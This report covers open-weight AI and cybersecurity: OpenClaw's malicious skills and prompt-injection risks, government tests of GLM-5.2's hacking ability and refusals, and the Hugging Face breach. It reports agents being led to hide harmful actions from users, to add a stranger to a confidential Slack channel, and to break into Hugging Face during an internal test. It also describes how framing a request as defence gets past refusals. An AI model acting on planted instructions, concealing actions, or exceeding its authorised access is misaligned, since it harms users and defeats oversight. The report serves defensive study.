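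Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October 2026, promising to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

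Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could not have filtered out what the base model had already learned, whereas O'Brien's team trained its models from scratch.

O'Brien thinks Moonshot's results look weak and worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. He thinks a robust safeguard would stop an open-weight model both from learning dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He believes building one will take new science, and that developers of open models have barely begun to invest in it.

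## OpenClaw: an open-source agent with a public store of add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. The owner sends it messages through a chat app such as Signal or Telegram, and the agent can read email, edit files and run commands. It has mostly raised the problem of how to protect the owner, whereas developers filter a model's training data to protect other people from whoever uses the model.

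The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. The project got its present name at the end of January 2026 and had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by early March. It offers roughly what ChatGPT plugins offered in 2023, but no company has to control the connection between the model and the tools. The owner chooses the model, the add-ons and most of the safeguards.

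### The program, the model and the skills

*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, divides OpenClaw into five parts, all inside one program that keeps running in the background. One part connects to the chat apps. Another, the gateway, is a small server that other programs use to reach the agent. A controller passes the conversation to a model, an execution engine carries out the model's tool calls, and a skill system loads add-ons.

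The controller can use closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or an open-weight model on the owner's machine. Like BMTools, OpenClaw is therefore an open harness even when the model is closed. The agent also keeps notes about its owner, its past work and its own role, and reads them in later conversations. If a planted instruction gets into these notes, it can keep affecting the agent long after the agent has read the email that contained it.

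Most add-ons are skills, which are folders containing instructions in a file called SKILL.md and often some scripts. The agent chooses among its skills by reading their short descriptions. When one looks useful, OpenClaw loads the full instructions into the model's context, and the model can then run the scripts.

Anyone can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry had more than 67,000 skills on 31 May 2026. OpenAI's plugin store had just over 1,000 plugins when it closed. An agent can also add skills without its owner choosing them. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets the agent browse the registry and install what it needs.

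### The Model Context Protocol

OpenClaw and many other harnesses connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP now fills the role of the manifest and interface specification. A service runs an MCP server, and the harness contains a client that connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a list of the values the tool needs. The harness puts these into the model's context.

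ClawHub's *RADAAR* page describes a typical plugin. It forwards calls for 94 tools to the MCP server of RADAAR, a service for managing social media accounts. If the owner wants a post to go out on Friday, the model writes a call to the tool `publishing_scheduler_post_schedule` with the text and the time. The client sends the call, the server schedules the post, and the model reads the server's reply.

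The harness can ask the owner for permission before sending this call, and RADAAR can refuse it because the plugin needs a key that belongs to a RADAAR account. MCP only carries the messages, so it cannot force a harness to ask for permission.

| | ChatGPT plugin, 2023 | MCP server | OpenClaw skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A description based on the manifest and specification | Tool descriptions that the server sends | The instructions in SKILL.md |
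| Where the code runs | On the plugin developer's server | On an outside server or the owner's computer | Usually on the owner's computer, with the owner's privileges |
| Who makes the call | OpenAI's platform | The client in the harness | The agent, using its own tools |
| Who checks the add-on | OpenAI | Nobody, unless a store or the owner does | ClawHub's automated review, if the skill comes from there |

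As in 2023, the model relies on a description that someone else wrote. Koc and colleagues warn that an agent may treat an MCP tool's description as an instruction, and that a server's operator can change the description later. A skill is meant to give the agent instructions, and its scripts also run next to the owner's files.

### Malicious skills and how researchers counted them

Iqbal and colleagues had found ChatGPT plugins that could attack their users, but on ClawHub attackers actually published malicious add-ons. Early in 2026 the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Koi later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew, according to Koc and colleagues. Some of the malicious skills installed programs that steal passwords, and others gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

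*MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them used the same trick of telling the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The numbers therefore reflect a few large campaigns more than hundreds of separate attackers. The method is also familiar from malware in other software registries. A few skills used tactics more specific to agents, such as rewriting the agent's account of what it is and what it should do.

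*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) looked at 82 skills that hid an attack behind an innocent purpose. The attack was a malicious installer in 34 of them. The other common attack was credential theft, in which the skill searched the computer for files containing passwords and access keys. Some others intercepted every message the user sent to the agent.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a stricter count in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, which list skills for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Pattern searches and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious ones. The researchers ran each of these in a sealed container with fake passwords and watched what it did. Two of them then examined the remaining 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. A single attacker, who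 imitated well-known brands, had made more than half of the 157. The registries removed all of them.

This method should rarely lead to false accusations against honest developers. It misses any skill that the first search did not pick out, and probably some that did nothing harmful during test runs of a minute or less.

A third figure comes from ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system. It uses a language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to assess each skill based on the results of three scanners and information about where the skill came from. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published its results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan classified 206 of them (0.3%) as malicious and another 25,504 as suspicious.

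The fall from 12% to 0.3% is not a reliable measure of how much safer ClawHub became. Koi audited a small registry during a large campaign, while ClawScan's figure covers only skills that were still public at the end of May, so it probably leaves out those already removed. ClawScan's verdicts are also automated, and a different model might have classified some skills differently.

The suspicious skills may matter as much as the malicious ones. ClawScan labels a skill suspicious when someone should review it before trusting it, often because it has broad powers or does not disclose what it does. One example is a genuine remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which also accepts commands through the chat app Telegram without clear limits on who may send them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that intent and risky powers should be measured separately. It cites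 a study of 473 popular skills in which researchers searched for configurations that would carry out a malicious action and found at least one for most of the skills.

Attackers were still active months later. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further cases, including two programs that steal data from Macs. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, although a download does not necessarily mean a victim. OpenAI had addressed this kind of attack in 2023 with a rule that it would remove any plugin that changed after review.

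### Exposed gateways and planted instructions

If the gateway accepts requests from strangers, an attacker can exploit the agent without a malicious skill. Whoever controls the gateway can use the agent's access to files, accounts and commands. Exposed installations are easy to look for because Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, can list OpenClaw gateways.

OpenClaw's *Security* page describes the current defaults. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. The ready-made container images accept outside connections by default, and OpenClaw tells their users to add a login. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. OpenClaw also has a command that checks whether the owner's settings have become less safe.

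Keeping the gateway local does not always prevent attacks. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of skill security, cites a flaw called ClawJacked, reported in February 2026, that let malicious websites hijack agents running on people's own computers. It also cites an OpenClaw security advisory about a way for outsiders to plant instructions in the program's logs.

OpenClaw also assumes that people who share a gateway trust each other. Its documentation tells people who do not trust each other to use separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate machines.

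Prompt injection is harder to fix than an open gateway, because reading other people's emails and documents is part of the agent's job.

The AI security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to see how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final answer. In one, text in a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary for the user.

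Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, so a real attacker would usually find it harder. But these rates are per attempt, and an attacker can send many emails.

### Local and hosted models compared

Three studies tested both open-weight and closed models. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models used to write compliance paperwork. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) tested models inside OpenClaw. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

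| Study | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 53%, Kimi K2 with reasoning 30% | Nova 1 Premier 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Gemini 3 Pro 16%, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Qwen2.5-7B 90%, Llama 3.1 8B 86%, Mistral-7B 84% | GPT-4o 56%, Claude Sonnet 5 11% |
| *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* | Llama 4 Maverick 35%, DeepSeek-R1 31% | GPT-5.2 37% |

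The best closed models did better than any open-weight model in the first two studies, but other closed models did about as badly as the open ones. The open models in the second study were also small and old, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their worse results could be due to their size rather than their openness. The third study found no advantage for the closed model. By contrast, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that attacks worked in more categories when OpenClaw ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 than on the closed GPT-5.4 mini.

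OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* guide cites the contest as a reason to choose a top model, because more capable models in the same family resisted attacks better. Claude models did show this pattern, but across all 13 models the link between capability and resistance was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The organisers think a developer's training methods matter more.

Results from newer open-weight models support that view. The AI company Reflection compared 11 of these models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), using the same harness and attack for all. The attack was a message in an email or other tool result. It was written as if it came from the user and asked the agent to do something for the attacker first. In two sets of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It succeeded 33% and 39% of the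 time against gpt-oss-120b, and 43% and 45% against Inkling 1T.

A near-zero score here is limited evidence of safety, because the attack never changed and a determined attacker would try others. The attack succeeded against Reflection's own model, Beam, only 3% to 4% of the time. Gray Swan then let an automated attacker make up to 200 attempts on each scenario in a wider set of tests, including prompt injection. Individual attempts rarely worked on Beam, but repeated attempts could still succeed in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry.

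Model size is the larger problem for someone who wants to run everything at home. Beam has 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, and using a hosted copy means giving up some of the privacy of running it locally. OpenClaw's guide says that the risk of prompt injection is often too high with small or old models if the agent has tools or reads untrusted text.

### How ordinary use can weaken an agent

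An agent's resistance to prompt injection can also change after installation. Some add-on software lets OpenClaw learn from its owner's feedback, either by writing new skills or by retraining the model. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes prompt injection easier even if no attacker interferes with the learning.

In the first phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and carry out the task in it, then praised the agent for doing so. In the second, the user asked only for a summary or report of a new text, but an outsider had added a task to it. An agent that had learned from the praise was more likely to also do the outsider's task. In one case, the agent added an unknown account to a company's confidential leadership channel on Slack.

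After 12 such lessons, the average success rate of attacks on gpt-oss-120b rose from 4.7% to 53.5%. The agent had learned to follow instructions in files, but not to do so only when the user asked. One of the skills it had written for itself contained a rule to execute every instruction embedded in a file. In a test with another model, the researchers added examples in which the user praised the agent for ignoring an embedded task, and the success rate of attacks fell from 36% to 6%.

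The starting rate of 4.7% is far below the 33% to 39% that Reflection measured for the same model. Wang and colleagues used a mild request at the end of a text, while Reflection's message impersonated the user. A score for resistance to prompt injection therefore depends on the harness and the attack as well as the model, so scores from different studies are not comparable.

### How much depends on the model being open

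Malicious skills threaten users of both open and closed models. The 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed came from registries for agents that mostly run on closed models. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested OpenClaw with four closed models and found that skills carrying malicious scripts succeeded at least 77% of the time on each. Attacks that consisted only of text in the skill's instructions succeeded 3.3% of the time on Claude Opus. So a good model can detect a strange instruction, but it offers little protection against a script that runs as part of an ordinary-looking skill.

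Open weights make some difference to the risk of prompt injection. An owner can retrain the model, as one of the learning systems in Wang and colleagues' study does, and may accidentally weaken its resistance. Open-weight models also use special markers to separate the user's message from other text. Some self-hosting software treats these markers as real even when they appear in a web page, so an attacker could use them to forge a message from the system. OpenClaw strips the common markers from outside text. OpenAI and Anthropic do this on their own servers for hosted models.

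Openness matters much more when the owner is the one causing harm. ClawScan's malicious skills include a browser tool openly advertised for getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. People install it willingly, and any harm is to the websites. ClawHub can refuse to distribute such a skill, but anyone can share the folder elsewhere. A count of malicious skills therefore combines skills that harm their users with skills that help users harm others, and these need different remedies.

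Resistance to planted instructions is also a poor guide to whether a model will refuse a malicious owner. Reflection tested such refusals separately, with a simulated user who began with a legitimate request and then pressed for something harmful over as many as 15 turns. Qwen 3.8 Max followed planted instructions in fewer than 1% of cases but went along with the malicious user in 13%, and gpt-oss-120b went along with the malicious user in 47%. The judge counted any practical step towards the harmful goal as going along, even if the model refused later.

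These results apply to the models as released. An owner who intends harm can use an uncensored copy of a model, but still has reason to keep its defences against planted instructions.

### What a self-hosting owner can do

The easiest protection to add is a standing instruction. Reflection added a short policy to its harness that tells the agent to treat tool results as information and take orders only from the user. The attack's success rates fell from 33% to 5% and from 39% to 12% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 43% to 1% and from 45% to 5% for Inkling 1T. The models' completion rates on ordinary tasks rose or fell by only a few percentage points.

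Other tests found smaller benefits. Wang and colleagues marked the beginning and end of each tool result so the model could recognise it as outside material, but this removed only about half of the increase that learning had caused. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* found that defences reduced successful attacks on every model but did not eliminate them. These measures will probably catch many simple attacks, but fewer from someone who adapts to them.

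Scanning skills before installation also helps, but a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners and found that they rarely agreed. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, caught 73% of the skills that ClawScan judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky powers and instructions, caught 7%. About a quarter of the skills that ClawScan judged malicious were flagged by none of the three, and ClawScan relied on other evidence for these, such as where the skill came from.

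SkillSpector also raised warnings about nearly half of all skills, including a third of those with a clean verdict. Its warnings describe what a skill could do, which helps owners who read them, but many people will probably ignore warnings that appear so often.

ClawHub's maintainers have proposed signing skills but had not introduced this when Koc and colleagues wrote. A signature can show who published a skill and that nobody else has altered it, which would help against impostors but not against a publisher who was dishonest from the start. Keeping a reviewed version guards against later changes to the skill itself, but its scripts may still download other software. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) gives the example of the software package Axios. An attacker obtained its maintainer's publishing credentials and released a malicious version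 under the real name.

Limiting what the agent can do reduces the need to judge every skill and email correctly. OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox, but the owner has to turn this on. Otherwise, commands run directly on the computer that hosts the gateway. A skill that searches for passwords in the sandbox will find none if the sandbox contains none. But a sandbox does not protect an email account the agent is allowed to use, because the agent can forward private messages without leaving the sandbox.

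For that reason, OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted text to a separate "reader" agent that has no tools or only read-only ones. The reader summarizes the text for the main agent. An instruction in an email then reaches an agent that cannot send anything. The instruction could still end up in the summary, so the main agent needs limits too. For small models, OpenClaw advises running every session in a sandbox and turning off web access unless the owner tightly controls what the agent reads.

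OpenClaw can also ask the owner to approve commands before they run. Software has to enforce this, because Kovalenko and Redchych found that models seldom ask for permission on their own. Approval must come before the action, because the contest showed that a hijacked agent can finish with an answer that looks normal. Approval works best for a few serious actions, since an owner who has to approve dozens of commands a day is unlikely to read them all.

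The outside service can set the firmest limit on what an agent does. In the Slack case, the agent could add a stranger to the leadership channel only because its account had permission to add people. If the owner had connected an account without that permission, Slack would have refused the request even if the attack had worked on the model, whether the model was open or closed.

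## GLM-5.2: government tests of an open-weight agent, and its use in defence

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, which published the weights on 16 June 2026. Z.ai built it for long tasks that use tools, the kind people give to agents such as OpenClaw. Within about a month of the release, government institutes in the United States and Britain had tested how well it could hack, and Hugging Face had used it to investigate a break-in on its own servers.

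GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model of its time. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives it 51 points on an index of general ability, seven more than the next-best open models. On a test of long agent tasks, where human performance counts as 1,000 points, it scored 1,524, about level with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. Its results were uneven, however, as it completed 78% of a set of tasks in a computer terminal but only 27% of tau3 banking, in which an agent serves simulated bank customers. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, described the model as crossing a threshold that earlier open models had not reached.

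### Counting the months between open and closed models

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

One part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen should be within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at a task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. The institute looked for closed models with about the same success rate and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty, four months after they came out.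 DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months before. It reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking.

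On this basis, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. These networks also have no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. A good result therefore does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

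The evidence that the gap is closing is not very strong. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, using a combined measure of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. These measures differ from AISI's, so they cannot show that the gap has widened again, but they do not suggest that it is shrinking steadily either.

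A lag in months can also obscure how far apart models are in ability at a given moment. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before those jumps. It was only a few months behind, but much weaker at hacking than the best closed models available in June.

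### How large the gap was in June 2026

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives scores for both of those newer models. The table shows some of these scores as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
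| CTF-Archive (difficult hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software problems) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 was close to the closed models on the two tests with short answers, but it fell much further behind when it had to build something over many steps. PortBench is also the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on its tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on its own software test, CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

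To combine scores from many tests, CAISI estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using a formula from research on human exams:

`chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))`

A model therefore has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks and estimated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability. A separate calculation suggested that it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability. AISI's results on narrow tasks had also suggested a match with Opus 4.6. The two institutes ran different tests, so their agreement makes the four-month figure more credible.

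The gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models may be smaller for an attacker than the table suggests. CAISI tested the closed models with their hosts' safeguards turned off, to measure their maximum capability, and the public cannot use those versions. GLM-5.2's scores come from the weights that anyone can download. An attacker can therefore get its 21% on ExploitBench, but a classifier might stop them long before they got the 38% that Opus 4.8 scored.

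### Long tasks, better harnesses and cost

AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the simulated network because it lacked a particular skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, points to the second explanation. Irregular tested the model on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research on real software. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks, and solved three that required it to adapt when its first approach failed. It completed none of the longer scenarios or open-ended research, although it often got through the early stages. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had comparable technical skill on short tasks but were better at completing an attack.

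A harness can do some of the work of keeping track of a long task, so a better one might help. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Iozzo tested this in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* by comparing open-weight models with Opus at finding software flaws. The open models did worse than Opus on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2's predecessor, was the best open model and matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as GLM-5, which suggests that its lead came from later training. Iozzo concludes that such training matters more than a model's architecture.

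Finding a flaw is a shorter task than breaking into a network, so these results may not carry over to AISI's 32-step attack. A good harness can also help closed models. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports on a test by the security company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, as many as some closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness. An open model that catches up through a new harness may fall behind again once someone runs a closed model in it.

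The open models are clearly cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised rates, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on narrow tasks that both always solved. An attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though this helps only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds.

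Running GLM-5.2 privately takes far more hardware than running gpt-oss. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. CAISI ran it in a compressed form with about one byte per parameter, so the weights alone fill roughly 744 gigabytes. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos had to run GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's own servers because a smaller model could not manage the work. Many users will likewise go through a host, which can monitor their accounts. Those with enough money can rent servers and install the weights themselves, as CAISI did.

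### Resistance to hijacking

CAISI also tested whether an outsider could take control of an agent running on GLM-5.2. It gave the agent invented emails, calendar entries and documents containing hidden instructions for four harmful tasks. The testers started with 31 publicly known attacks. In a trial round, they found the most effective attack against each model for a given task and hiding place, then used it in the real test, as a careful attacker would. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

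They then used software that repeatedly proposes new attacks and adapts them to the target model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This evidence is more limited because it covers only one harmful task and one hiding place, with five runs of the software. But it fits what Gray Swan found for Beam, where single attempts rarely worked and repeated ones often did.

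The closed models also had their hosts' safeguards switched on for this test, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 alone, as someone hosting it themselves would. Some of the American models' advantage may come from the software around them, not the models themselves. If so, someone hosting GLM-5.2 could gain part of that advantage by adding similar software to their own harness.

### Refusing in chat, complying with tools

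CAISI asked GLM-5.2 for help with hacking in two ways, and the model responded very differently to each. In the first, CAISI sent it 30 single chat messages, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then added a known jailbreak, using whichever of 30 worked best on each model. Most requests still failed, and the jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

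The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which the model works as an agent. In each task, the model is given a version of the software that runs scripts in Chrome and a known flaw in it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard stopped it, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

Only the chat messages stated a harmful purpose, so the chat and agent tests differ in more than the use of tools. The results therefore don't establish that the model's refusal training covers conversation but not action. The table shows which combinations there is evidence for.

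| | Openly malicious purpose | No malicious purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Refused most of 30 requests | Hackers report that claiming to defend a company is enough |
| Agent with tools | Not part of CAISI's test | Refused none of 10 tasks |

CAISI's summary emphasises the stated purpose of a request, concluding that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". The hackers' reports in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* support this, though they are only forum posts that security companies passed on. They also explain why the model seemed easy to fool on the forums but fairly robust in CAISI's chat test. The jailbreaks in CAISI's set left the request plainly malicious, whereas a false story about defence makes the request itself look legitimate.

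Other models provide some further evidence. The released gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking puzzles either, and these had no malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro did occasionally refuse AISI's narrow tasks, which it worked on with tools, so having tools does not always switch refusals off. (AISI got past these refusals by repeating the attempt a few times.)

Tool use may still make some difference. Gpt-oss-120b resisted nearly all the known tricks for obtaining criminal advice in OpenAI's chat test, but went along with Reflection's malicious user in 47% of agent conversations. Those conversations began with a legitimate request and gradually became harmful, so this comparison also mixes the effect of tools with the effect of less openly malicious requests. A better test would give GLM-5.2, as an agent, the openly malicious requests it refused in chat, and ask it in chat for the attacks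 it built as an agent. For now, the lack of an openly malicious purpose is the better-supported explanation.

It is also a fairly reasonable way for a model to behave. Security researchers build attacks on known flaws to find out how serious the flaws are, and university researchers developed ExploitBench itself. A model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. But refusals that depend on users' stated intentions mostly stop people who admit they are planning a crime.

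The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications) set by SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This appears to contradict CAISI's tests, in which the model refused most malicious hacking requests and some sensitive biology questions, though it refused fewer of the biology questions than American models did. SaferAI was comparing the models' capabilities, so the most likely explanation is that it gave its tasks no malicious purpose. They would then resemble ExploitBench, where CAISI also saw no refusals, and SaferAI's finding is best read as applying to tasks of that kind.

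CAISI tested the model with its refusal training in place and describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. As with gpt-oss, though, removing the refusals could hardly help with hacking tasks that the model never refused.

Z.ai reported no results on hacking ability, hijacking or refusals, and published no safety framework for the model. OpenAI ran its worst-case test of gpt-oss before release, whereas most of the public evidence on GLM-5.2 came from outsiders who tested the weights after release.

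By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently in SaferAI's evaluation that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Such refusals would frustrate an attacker, but they could also hinder a company investigating a real attack.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion that an autonomous agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, since Hugging Face's servers process the data that people upload. Over a weekend, it collected several credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers through many thousands of small actions. It also gained access to some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with the public models and datasets on the site.

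Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of language models that sort through its security alerts. To find out what the attacker had done, it wanted other AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried closed models through their commercial interfaces. The requests contained many real attack commands, and the hosts' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

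The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face writes that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model was self-hosted, none of the attacker's data, or the credentials mentioned in it, left the company's systems. That would have been a reason to prefer an open model even if the closed ones had done the analysis.

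The job also suited GLM-5.2. An agent can read a log in sections, so the work probably relied more on the technical skill that Irregular found in short tasks than on the long chains of steps at which the model failed. An investigation also has no apparent malicious purpose, so it was unlikely to trigger the refusals that CAISI saw in chat.

When Hugging Face published its report on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. It pointed out that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards had blocked its own investigators, and called this an asymmetry. Five days later, as ORF Middle East reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The breach therefore shows that a defender can need a model that no outside company can restrict, but it is no evidence that open weights had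 helped an attacker.

OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and began helping Hugging Face's staff use OpenAI's models for defence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). If this had happened a week earlier, the blocked analysis might not have required GLM-5.2.

Hosted models also refused requests from at least one defender besides Hugging Face. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that asked for security work, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker, and got refusals from both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne reports that Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity to an older model, and that OpenAI designed Sol's protections to block such work.

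### Should every defender have an unrestricted model?

Hugging Face concluded from the breach that defenders should choose a capable model they can run themselves, and vet it before they need it. The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Clément Delangue, its co-founder and chief executive, went further, writing on X that all defenders, not just a selected few, need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones", and arguing that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated and replied that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos thinks attackers would benefit sooner, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, whereas a hospital needs longer.

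The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue. Few victims have the company's GPUs or its knowledge of language models. A hospital under attack could not install GLM-5.2 itself and would need a security firm to do it, which is possible but slower. Hugging Face also distributes open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in their use. But Papadatos's reply does not help a defender who needs a model today and is refused by every host.

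This problem also limits the usefulness of the lag between closed and open models. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Only defenders approved by the models' hosts can prepare this way. ORF Middle East puts the number at a few hundred organisations for the most capable American models, and notes that no list can anticipate who will be attacked next. Other defenders may go without this kind of preparation for much of the four to seven months.

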